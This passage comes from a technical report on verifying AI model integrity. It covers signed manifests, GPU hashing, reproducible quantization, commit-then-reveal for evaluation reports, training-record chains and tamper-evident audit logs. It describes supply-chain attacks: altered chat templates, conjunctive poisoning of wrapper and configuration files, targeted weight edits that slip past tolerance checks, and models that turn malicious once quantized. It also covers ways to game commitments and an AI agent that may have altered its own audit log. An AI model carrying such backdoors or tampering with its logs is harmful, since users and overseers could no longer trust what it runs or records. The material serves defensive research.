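
Someone then changes one byte of the chat template. The company's software first checks the signature on the manifest, which is still valid because the manifest is unchanged. It then hashes the five files on disk and compares the digests with those in the manifest. Four match, but the template's digest is now `0d7f...` instead of `91c4...`, so the check fails. The comparison also shows which file changed.

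The attacker could put `0d7f...` in the manifest, but then the signature would fail. If the attacker also signed the new manifest with another key, that signature would be valid, and the company would detect the change only by checking who made the signature. The library has no default setting for verification, so the company has to state which key, certificate or account it expects.

The check also fails if someone swaps the names of the two shards, because the manifest pairs each digest with a path. Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, and verification failed. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure they have not added any files either.

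If Z.ai itself corrects the template, it has to sign a new manifest, but the other four digests stay the same and users need to download only the new template. The old signature remains valid, so an attacker could offer the old release, with its faulty template, to someone who doesn't know about the new one.

### Hashing very large models

Signing a manifest takes milliseconds, while reading and hashing the weights takes nearly all the time. Sigstore published timings from a single run of an early version of its library on Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing the model took 12.2 seconds, or 2.1 seconds when the software hashed one-gigabyte pieces in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors, it took about two minutes either way.

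At the same speeds, signing the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 would take about 23 minutes, 4 minutes and almost 4 hours respectively. Signing it in 4 minutes requires storage that can deliver almost 7 gigabytes a second. With slower storage, reading the files takes longer than hashing them.

These times are acceptable for a check after download. Checking a model every time a server loads it protects against tampering on the company's own machines, but the delay is a bigger obstacle there. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. Google advised in 2025 that developers sign models during training and that users verify them before every use.

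Sentry hashes the model on the GPU that will run it. Gan and Ghodsi tested it on five models, the largest of which was GPT2-XL at 8.6 gigabytes. A CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. The fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function, and SHA-3 gained the most. With SHA-256, for which CPUs have special instructions, the gain was at most about 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on a faster one.

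Kimi K3 is about 180 times the size of GPT2-XL and does not fit on one GPU, so these results can't simply be scaled up. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives estimated rather than measured hashing times. Hashing 100 gigabytes would take several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU, and a model near one terabyte could take an ordinary processor tens of minutes. Moving Kimi K3's weights to GPU memory would add about 49 seconds at the paper's connection speed of 32 gigabytes a second, but a server about to run the model has to move them anyway.

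Checking the weights on the GPU also protects against an attacker with access to the machine who could alter the files after a CPU checks them but before the GPU loads them. Sentry hashes the weights where the GPU will use them. It splits them into blocks and combines the block hashes in a Merkle tree, so the result differs from the usual SHA-256 digest of a file. The signer and the verifier must therefore use the same construction. The tokenizer and chat template need a separate check.

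### Who signs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company uses OMS with a certificate, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. One of NVIDIA's examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that copy shows only that NVIDIA vouched for the files, so a user who wants to know whether they match Meta's release needs a digest or signature from Meta.

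NVIDIA's instructions have the user download its certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled the service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A company can guard against this by keeping a certificate from an earlier download or confirming the certificate through another channel. NVIDIA also signs just before publication, so a model altered between training and signing would still get a valid signature. Sigstore's developers suggest having the training software sign the model when saving it.

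IBM uses Sigstore and announced that it had signed all the Granite 4.0 models it put on Hugging Face. Its *Granite* page still describes the family as cryptographically signed at version 4.1. The verification instructions list the expected signing account and IBM's own login service. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing checks. Red Hat separately signs a packaged version of one Granite model with its own product key, so that signature again identifies the distributor.

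These companies' practices don't show what other developers do. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have released open weights, but a company using them should not assume that the latest releases are signed. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped develop OMS, reported that Google was prototyping model signing, but a prototype doesn't show that Google signs its releases. For each release, the company needs to look for a signature file beside the weights and for the matching certificate or account name on the developer's website.

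If a release has no signature, the company may still find digests. Gan and Ghodsi note that model cards on Hugging Face can list a checksum for each file if the publisher supplies one, but that users have no certain way to verify it. Comparing a file with such a digest can reveal a damaged download, but not a deliberate replacement of both the file and the digest, which is a risk whenever the two are stored together.

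Model hubs could make signing routine. OpenSSF has proposed that a hub sign each model at upload under the uploader's account, verify the signature and display the result. The hub would also control which accounts may sign for an organisation. This would make it harder for a stranger to pass off a model as Qwen's, though not for someone who had stolen a Qwen account. Users who relied on the displayed result without checking the signature themselves would also be trusting the hub.

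### Files outside the signature

A signature on the weights alone does not cover other files that affect what users see. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines two of them: the wrapper code, which builds the prompt and formats the answer, and the configuration file that the wrapper reads. The attacker republishes a well-known model with its weights intact but both files altered. Each file can look harmless on its own because the change takes effect only when they run together.

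Arif and colleagues used harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the model's answers. On five recent models, the change appeared in 91–100% of cases without a defence, and in 75–82% when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration. The signature is unlikely to explain the drop, because it can't block changes to files it doesn't cover. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to the way tasks format and filter the output.

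Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack because altering either file then breaks the signature. This works only if the user checks who signed the bundle and runs the wrapper that came with the release. If the company writes its own wrapper, it has to sign and check that code itself, because Z.ai's signature can't cover it.

By default, OMS covers the whole folder except files used by the version-control system Git, but users can exclude other paths. Anything on this ignore list can change without affecting the verification result, so the list should be short, and a verifier should not accept a longer one from the model's supplier.

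### Quantized copies

People who run models on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often made by someone other than the developer. The popular program llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number that is later multiplied by the scale. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.32 is stored as 3 and restored as 0.3. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can also use a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text, which shows where errors matter most.

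A quantized copy has a different digest from the original, and the two digests do not show that the files are related, so Z.ai's signature on the 16-bit files does not cover a 4-bit copy, and neither does an anchor of their digest. Whoever makes the copy can sign or anchor it, but they could also do so after planting a hidden behaviour in it.

Quantizing a model takes far less computation than training it, so other people can repeat the step and compare the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether publishers disclose enough for others to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. Two had no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they looked for the source weights, the version of the quantizing program, any calibration file, and a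 record of the program's build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

None of the 198 had all four. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for as many as 148, and 19 model cards named the llama.cpp version, but none recorded the full build environment, partly because GGUF has no standard field for it. The files may still be reproducible, because a checker can try likely environments and see whether one gives a match.

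Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same publisher, who had released the source weights and calibration files. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards. The cards omit a compiler setting and the recipe, which states the number format of each tensor (one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model). The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the single 4-bit format suggested by a label such as "Q4_K_M", and the file's header lists these choices. When Liu and Tsai supplied both the recipe and the compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five on arm64, the type in recent Apple computers. The comparison covered the weights but not descriptive metadata.

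The compiler setting controls whether a processor rounds after multiplying two numbers or only after adding a third to the result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. If it combines the two steps and rounds once at the end, the answer is 0.0001. Differences this small can lead llama.cpp to choose another scale for a block, which changes the stored weights. Liu and Tsai tested four number formats and found that turning off the combined step made the weights in each format identical on both types of processor, with no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. llama.cpp did not turn it off by default, and a proposed change to make the program's output consistent was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

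Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one file in any of the six configurations they tried. It came from an older version of llama.cpp, which is compiled for the exact processor of the machine that builds it. The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless because the stored bytes differed only in blocks where every weight was zero.

A publisher also has to release the exact calibration file, not just describe how it was made. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and model, and none of its 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 1 part in 18,000, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

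The trial was small, and most of the models came from the Qwen family. In a further test, Liu and Tsai reproduced both files they tried from a Granite model, again with the recipe supplied for the 4-bit file. The same publisher had made that copy too, so the results don't show how often other publishers' files could be reproduced.

### Why a near match is not enough

A checker who can't reproduce a file exactly might accept one that is very close. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this would miss. In a 4-bit copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights, two honest builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, and nearly all the differences were tiny. Random tampering made larger changes to each weight, so it was usually detectable. But a checker who didn't know the build environment would have to allow for so much honest variation that about two million random changes could go unnoticed.

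Deliberate changes are harder to catch. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly adjusting values linked to a single word. The method worked on two of three prompts, and all the changes were small enough to pass their statistical tests. Any of these edits would have changed the digest, so an exact comparison would have detected it.

Checking a random sample of the file is not a good shortcut either. If a file has *N* blocks, someone has altered *m* of them, and the checker recomputes *k*, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

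```
1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)
```

where C(*n*, *k*) again counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 10 blocks in a million are altered, recomputing 1% of the file finds one about 10% of the time. For a 95% chance, the checker has to recompute about 26%. If only one block is altered, the figure is 95%, and at that point the checker might as well do the whole file.

### Signed records of a transformation

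The missing link is a signed statement of how the copy was made. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model has a certain digest from the claim that a certain process produced it from certain inputs. For a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, Liu and Tsai's findings imply that the statement should contain

- the digest of the source weights;
- the recipe for each tensor;
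- the digest of the exact calibration file, if there is one;
- the version of the quantizing program, its compiler settings and the type of processor;
- the digests of the tokenizer, the chat template and anything else packed into the file;
- the digest of the finished copy.

The person who made the copy signs this statement. As with software packages, independent rebuilders can then repeat the conversion and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log, for users who can't do the conversion themselves. If two rebuilders disagree, anyone else can repeat it to see who is right.

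The chain also has to reach Z.ai's original files. GGUF publishers normally convert a developer's release to a 16-bit GGUF file before quantizing it, and that file has a new digest as well. Liu and Tsai reproduced this first conversion exactly for the one repository they tried. If both steps are reproducible, a user can trace the 4-bit file back to Z.ai's signature.

Existing formats don't require all of this. A draft IETF format for recording a model's history includes digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined, including this draft, requires the calibration file or a description of the build environment detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. The draft also allows a margin of error for each layer, which could let through targeted edits like theirs. The SLSA format has general fields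 that could hold the missing details but does not require them for models.

As with software, rebuilding model weights from their source does not reveal whether the source is malicious. Other researchers have prepared models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantized. Someone would have to test the quantized version to find the problem.

Fine-tuned copies, which are released models trained further on new data, are harder to verify than quantized ones. Repeating the fine-tuning takes much more computation than repeating quantization and may not give identical bits on different hardware. A signed record can still name the original weights, the data and the settings, which makes the signer accountable for the claim, but most readers will have to trust the signer because they can't check it themselves.

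Two cases are easier. Some fine-tuning methods keep the original weights and store all changes in a small extra file called an adapter. If the publisher distributes the two separately, Z.ai's signature still covers the original files, and the publisher needs to sign only the adapter and a statement naming its base model. Other methods retrain some layers and freeze the rest. Sentry can produce a digest for each layer, so a user could confirm that the frozen layers match the original, provided both copies store them in the same format.

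### Models served through an API

Many leading models are available only through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers. Customers never have the weights, so they can't hash them. A provider could still anchor or sign a digest of the weights on the day of release. An auditor with access to the servers could later check that the stored weights match the digest, and the provider could not quietly substitute another one. But neither anchoring nor signing shows customers that those weights produced the answers they received.

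A provider could also sign each answer, which would help a customer prove what the provider had sent. However, the provider could name a model in the signed message that it had not used. Linking an answer to particular weights requires evidence about the computation itself. Liu and Tsai list several approaches to this, including cryptographic proofs that a model computed an answer correctly, compact commitments to the model's internal activity, and exact replays of a run by an auditor. Secure hardware could also sign a statement of which program it ran on which inputs.

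Customers who use a model through an API can verify the software on their own side. Arif and colleagues' altered wrapper also worked with such models, changing the answer after the provider had sent it. In their test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, when no defence was in place, the change appeared in 94% of cases. A signature covering all the client files would protect against this, even though customers cannot access the weights.

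## Training records and evaluation reports

Developers usually keep training records private, as they do the weights of models offered only through an API. Evaluation reports also start out private, and the public may later see only part of them. A signature on the published version doesn't show whether anyone changed the text while it was private. To make such changes detectable, the author has to publish a digest of the text before anyone has a reason to change it.

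### Commit-then-reveal

In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a sentence with its letters scrambled, so that he could claim a discovery about Saturn without revealing it. Kepler read the letters as a message about two moons of Mars. A digest is a better commitment than an anagram because it ties its author to a single text, while the same letters can fit more than one sentence.

Suppose an evaluator finishes a report on 1 October, sends it to the developer for review, and publishes it on 5 November. To use commit-then-reveal, the evaluator chooses a random value *r*, which stops others from guessing the contents, and computes

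```
c = H(r ‖ report)
```

On 1 October the evaluator signs *c*, gets a timestamp for the signature, and publishes all three. On 5 November it releases the report and *r*, and readers check that the two together produce the same *c*.

A signature made on 5 November would show only that the evaluator vouched for the published text. The commitment also shows that this text existed by 1 October and did not change during the review. If the evaluator corrected a mistake during the review, the evaluator will have to explain why the digests don't match.

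An evaluator can also commit to a test plan, including the questions, the scoring rule and the number of attempts, before running any tests. Readers would then notice if the evaluator committed to ten attempts but reported only the one that succeeded. This helps somewhat with completeness, although the evaluator could still have tried the test privately before writing the plan.

### Committing to every score from 0 to 100

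Suppose a developer wants credit for predicting its next model's score on an outside test. It writes 101 statements, one for each whole-number score from 0 to 100, and commits to each one separately. When the tester announces a score of 73, the developer reveals that statement and never mentions the other 100. The digest matches, the signature is valid and the date is correct. But the commitment is not evidence that the developer predicted the score, because it could have revealed a matching statement for any score.

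The trick takes almost no work. A computer makes 101 digests in well under a second, and the developer can put them in one Merkle tree and anchor only the root. A tree with seven levels can hold 128 entries, so the inclusion proof for the chosen statement needs at most seven digests. Counting ledger entries won't expose the trick, because the developer makes only one. The inclusion proof won't look suspicious either, since OpenTimestamps routinely combines digests from many unrelated people.

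Longer documents don't protect against a dishonest evaluator, who needs to write only two reports, one calling the model safe and one calling it dangerous, rather than every possible report.

The trick works only when the person who made the commitments can choose which one to show, so the simplest remedy is to give the commitment to someone in advance. If an evaluator sends a regulator a single digest before the test, the regulator will expect the evaluator to open that one.

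A public register would extend this protection to everyone. Each entry would contain the commitment, the name of the organisation that made it, the digest of the model's weights, and the version of the test. The operator would accept only one entry for each combination of organisation, model and test. A SCITT transparency service could adopt this as its registration policy. For the rule to work,

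- the operator has to check names, because a developer with 101 accounts could make 101 entries;
- readers have to know in advance which register counts, or the developer could use several;
- everyone has to open their commitments by a deadline, and the register has to list those who don't.

Without the deadline, an evaluator could commit honestly to results on twenty tests and open only the five it liked.

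A signed statement that only one commitment exists is a weaker remedy. It has to be public from the start, because a developer who hid it inside the committed document could put the same sentence in all 101 versions and show readers only one. Even a public statement can't prevent a second commitment, but if one is found under the same signature, the developer has lied. The risk of being caught may deter an organisation that has a reputation or a contract to lose.

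These remedies don't stop someone from running a test twenty times in private and then committing to the best result. An independent tester has less reason to do that than the developer does, and a complete log of the runs would make it easier to detect.

### A chain of training records

Commitments are also useful during training, which can take months and produces many intermediate files. The developer can hash the documents in the dataset and combine them in a Merkle tree, then hash the training code and the settings. The settings include the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At intervals the developer also saves and hashes a checkpoint, a copy of the weights as they stand. Each record includes the digest of the one before:

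```
S(0) = ( dataset root, code digest, settings digest, digest of starting weights )
S(k) = ( H(S(k-1)), data used since the last checkpoint, digest of checkpoint k )
```

If the developer signs and timestamps each record as training proceeds, it can't later swap the dataset in S(0) without invalidating every later record. It also can't invent a history afterwards, because the timestamps would be too late. A dishonest developer could still keep two chains for the same run and reveal the better one, so training records also need the remedies for multiple commitments.

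If anyone is to examine the checkpoints, the developer has to keep them as well as their digests. For a model the size of Kimi K3, 100 checkpoints would take up 156 terabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser state, extra values that the training software uses to decide how much to change each weight.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), the draft IETF format that Liu and Tsai examined for quantized models, proposes a chain of records that continues after training. The chain starts with a signed record of the training data, followed by records for the weights, any quantized copy, and the deployment on a server. The server then signs each answer it gives to a user. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the dataset. The draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard,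 and its March 2026 version had an expiry date of 2 October.

The link between data and weights is the weakest part of the draft. The record for the weights contains the digest of the training-data record, but it has no field for the digest of the training code or settings, and the chain has no intermediate checkpoints. An auditor can confirm that the developer named a dataset when signing the weights, but can't use these records to test whether the weights were trained on it. The statements that all the documents are licensed and that a search for poisoned data found none also rest only on the developer's word.

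Sharif also specifies signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, which has been a poor choice since the NSA's December warning. Sharif says future revisions will add ML-DSA.

### Finding one document in a dataset

With a Merkle root for the dataset, the developer can prove that a particular document was in it without releasing the rest. A newspaper that suspected the developer of using its articles could ask for an inclusion proof. But to check the proof, it would need the exact bytes that were hashed, and developers usually strip out menus and formatting before training.

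Proving that a document is absent is harder. An ordinary Merkle tree offers no short proof of absence, because the document could be under any branch. If the developer sorts the entries by digest, it can show the two neighbouring entries that the newspaper's digest would have to fall between. This proves that those exact bytes are absent, but doesn't rule out a slightly edited copy.

Inclusion proofs can also reveal a little about other documents. Sharif's draft hashes each document without adding a random value, and an inclusion proof contains the digest of the neighbouring entry. Someone who guesses that the neighbour is a well-known web page can check by hashing the page and comparing the digests.

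### Showing that a model was trained on the data

A digest of a dataset doesn't show what data the developer used to train the model. A developer could publish the digest of a fully licensed dataset, add a million pirated books before training, and publish the digest of the resulting weights. Both digests would be correct, but the claim that the model was trained only on the licensed dataset would be false.

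One way to test the connection is to repeat some of the training. Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *y* as *w* × *x*. At each step the training software moves the weight to reduce the squared error:

```
new w = w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y)
```

In the record, the weight starts at 1 and the training example is *x* = 1, *y* = 3. A checker who repeats the step gets 1 − 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 3) = 1.4. If the next checkpoint contains 1.8, the developer must have used something else, such as *y* = 5. Inventing data that leads to a desired result is easy with one weight but much harder with billions, unless the checker allows a wide margin for rounding differences between machines.

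Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so a checker would normally repeat only a sample of the stages between checkpoints. Sampling often misses small deceptions, as it does with blocks of a quantized file. If a run has 1,000 stages and the developer used secret data in ten of them, repeating 50 stages at random has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. The checker also needs the data, code and checkpoints, and few developers are as open as OPEN-1B's.

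In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed using this kind of check to enforce rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally record a digest of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for training records that accounted for each digest. They would repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted, so the developer wouldn't have to give them its data. A developer might keep perfect records for one model and none for another, and the chip records address this problem, which no chain of signatures can. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, so the proposal also required tracking them from the factory.

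Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that need less computation. One relies on the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer says it used certain documents between checkpoints 6 and 7, the model's predictions of those documents should improve noticeably at checkpoint 7. Documents that the developer listed but never used won't show the same improvement. The test is less useful for finding data the developer left off the list, because the checker doesn't have those documents to test.

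They also had the developer commit to the random seed before training. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose the starting weights or the data order afterwards to fit an invented history. In their experiments, the combined tests caught every attack known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained. The experiments used small language models. Someone who added only a few harmful documents would be much harder to catch than someone who replaced a large share of the data.

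### Training inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can produce evidence during training, so nobody has to repeat the training to check it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this approach to a whole series of training steps that different companies may carry out.

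1. Before a step begins, the Atlas software hashes every input and checks it against a log of expected digests. The log is a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.
2. The step runs inside the protected area, and the software records what it does.
3. The software hashes the outputs and signs a record of the step with a key generated in the protected area.
4. The record includes the digests of the earlier records for all the inputs. A fine-tuned model's record would therefore lead back to both the original model and the new data.

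A developer using Atlas couldn't simply list a dataset that the training program never read. The verifier still has to examine the program, because a program can read a document and then ignore it. Poisoned data also gets a valid digest, so the log of expected digests is only as reliable as the people who approved them.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and used it to fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. The prototype lengthened training time by less than 8%, and saving the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. The researchers describe the performance tests as preliminary, and both models are far smaller than GLM-5.2. They also name limited support for verifying GPUs as an obstacle, which is serious because large models are trained almost entirely on GPUs.

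Atlas assumes that nobody will physically attack the hardware. This assumption is reasonable when a developer rents computers from a cloud company and wants to check the company's work, but less so when a regulator wants to check a developer that owns the machines and can tamper with them. Repeating the training on other computers avoids this problem, so a regulator might use hardware records for most stages and repeat a few of them.

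### Who should sign an evaluation report

A developer's signature on an evaluation report shows that the developer endorses it, but readers are more likely to worry that the developer changed it. The evaluator's signature matters more because it shows that the organisation that ran the tests vouches for the published text. The evaluator may also disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

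The developer's signature helps identify the model. If Z.ai signs the manifest for GLM-5.2 and CAISI includes the manifest's digest in its signed report, a company can confirm that its files are the ones CAISI tested. CAISI ran an 8-bit version, so it would also have to give the digest of the files it ran and a record of any conversion.

The report should identify the test just as precisely:

```
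weights     digest of the files tested, and of the developer's signed manifest
test        digest of the questions, answer key and grading software
settings    digest of a file with the prompts, tools, limits and sampling options
attempts    number planned and number completed
```

Evaluation settings can change a score as much as the model does. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 fell when CAISI left out one prompt. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said that an agent with a weaker model could outperform one with a stronger model if it had better surrounding software.

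An evaluator can publish a test's digest while keeping the questions secret. If two reports contain the same test digest, readers know that both models faced the same questions.

When a model is available only through an API, the evaluator usually has to rely on the developer to say which weights it tested. An evaluator working inside the company could compute the digest of the weights on the company's servers if it had sufficient access.

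Reviews of reports need the same kind of link. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. A date is enough to tell two versions apart if everyone is honest and nobody makes a second change on the same day. A digest would identify the exact text, even of a version the public can't read. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, included a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the company had removed from the public one.

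### Withholding three parts of a 40-part report

Readers who have only a redacted version of a report cannot check it against a single digest of the full report, because removing one word changes the digest. The evaluator can avoid this by committing to each part separately.

Suppose a report has 40 parts. Before the developer sees it, the evaluator chooses a separate random value for each part and computes

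```
c(i) = H( r(i) ‖ i ‖ part(i) )     for i = 1 to 40
```

The evaluator signs the list of 40 digests, gets a timestamp for the signature, and publishes the list, which is only 1,280 bytes long. The developer then requires the evaluator to withhold parts 12, 13 and 31. The evaluator publishes the other 37 parts with their random values, and keeps the text and random values of the withheld parts. Readers hash each part they receive and compare the result with the list.

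| What a reader finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| The text is there and its digest matches (37 parts) | Nobody has changed or moved the part since the commitment |
| The list has a digest but the text is missing (3 parts) | Someone has withheld the part |
| The text is there but its digest doesn't match (none here) | Someone has changed the part since the commitment |

Each part needs its own random value. If all 40 shared one, publishing it with the 37 open parts would let anyone test guesses about a short withheld part, such as a single number.

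Cryptographers have studied such schemes, called redactable signatures, since the early 2000s. One difficulty is that anyone can redact. A website could copy the report, drop part 20 because it was embarrassing, and present the remaining 36 parts, all of which would match. The evaluator should therefore also sign the final version, with a statement that lists parts 12, 13 and 31 as the only ones it withheld and names who asked for each redaction.

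The size of the parts also affects how much readers can see. If part 12 is ten pages long and the developer objects to disclosing one figure, readers lose all ten pages. Committing to each paragraph separately reduces the loss but reveals more about how the report is laid out.

Reviewers also ask for wording changes, which this method handles less well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusions. If METR had committed to each paragraph of the earlier draft, the edited paragraphs would have failed the check. METR could then have released the old wording beside the new so readers could judge whether the changes were minor.

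### Redaction terms in the late 2026 agreements

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or stop its publication, though Anthropic did neither. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its results. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can no longer veto findings. Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

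The first large test came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR describes the company's right more broadly, as covering any non-public information in the post. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

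A part-by-part commitment would fit these terms, because a digest with a secret random value reveals nothing about the withheld text. It would let readers confirm that the redactions were the only changes, which they otherwise have to take on trust. But it wouldn't show how much the redactions matter. In the 40-part example, the 37 open parts might contain only background and methods, while the other three contain all the evidence. METR's table and its statement about what its findings depended on are more useful for judging the importance of the redactions.

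Readers also can't tell how a missing passage would change the meaning of the text around it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. If Anthropic had published a separate commitment to each paragraph of the private version, the public could have seen that nearby text was missing or different, but only someone with both versions could have known that this text weakened the public claim.

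*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes OpenAI's newer arrangements and names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Commit-then-reveal is useful when publication is delayed, since a digest published when the assessor finishes would show whether the text changed in the meantime. The commitment could also cover the assessor's account of its working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain these conditions publicly, including the limits on its work.

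Those limits matter because a commitment covers only what the assessor wrote, which can describe only what the assessor saw. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the assessors credible and their planned investigations valuable.

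A dispute in the British Parliament shows where a digest of a full report would be useful. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

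If Anthropic agrees, the committee will want to know that the copy is the full text METR wrote. If METR had signed a list of digests before the redactions, the committee could use it to check every part, including the withheld ones, without trusting Anthropic's copy. It would also need the random values for the withheld parts, so METR would have to keep them and be free to hand them over.

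## Audit logs of AI systems

An audit log keeps growing while the system runs, unlike a finished evaluation report, which an evaluator can commit to once. A digest that the operator publishes in the morning therefore doesn't cover entries added that afternoon. The operator may also be the party under suspicion, whereas people who check a downloaded model usually worry about outsiders. Omitting an entry is often the most damaging thing anyone can do to a log, and it leaves no altered file for a checker to find.

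Suppose the company that downloaded GLM-5.2 uses it to run a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent sends $450 to the wrong person, and an insurer later asks who approved the payment. The log should show this, but the insurer has to consider whether an intruder, the company or the agent has changed it.

### Hash chains

The simplest protection is to link each entry to the one before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, defines the chain as follows, where *e(i)* is entry number *i*:

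```
L(0) = 0
L(i) = H( L(i-1) ‖ e(i) )
```

The latest value is the head of the chain. Changing entry 3 of 1,000 changes *L*(3) and every later value, so anyone who kept the old head will notice. Kao proves that anyone who could make two different logs with the same head could also find a collision in the hash function. Kao calls this property non-equivocation, but an operator can still show different logs to two people who never compare heads.

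*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library, published in July, that records the steps of AI-assisted work. Each entry points to the earlier steps it relied on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work back to the source documents. Chaining entries takes little computing time. Adding one took about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 0.24 for a plain list, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani also made 2,000 random changes to test logs, divided equally among edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order, and the software detected all of them.

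Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could alter an entry and then recompute the rest of the chain to hide the change. At the speeds reported in the paper, recomputing 100,000 entries would take about four seconds.

Deleting the newest entries is easier still, because the shorter chain is valid without recomputing any hashes. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. A chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. Nakrani must therefore have left the last entry in place, or the software must have checked the log against an expected number of entries.

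### Keys that are replaced and destroyed

An intruder who takes over the logging machine at 3 pm may want to rewrite the entries from that morning. Forward-secure logging prevents this because the machine has already destroyed the keys that protected those entries. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published an early scheme of this kind in 1999, and Bindschaedler and colleagues build on their work.

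In a simplified version, the logging machine and a trusted verifier start with the same secret key, *K*(1). For each entry, the machine computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without the key. It then replaces the key with the key's digest and erases the old key.

```
tag(i)  = MAC( K(i), L(i) )
K(i+1)  = H( K(i) )
```

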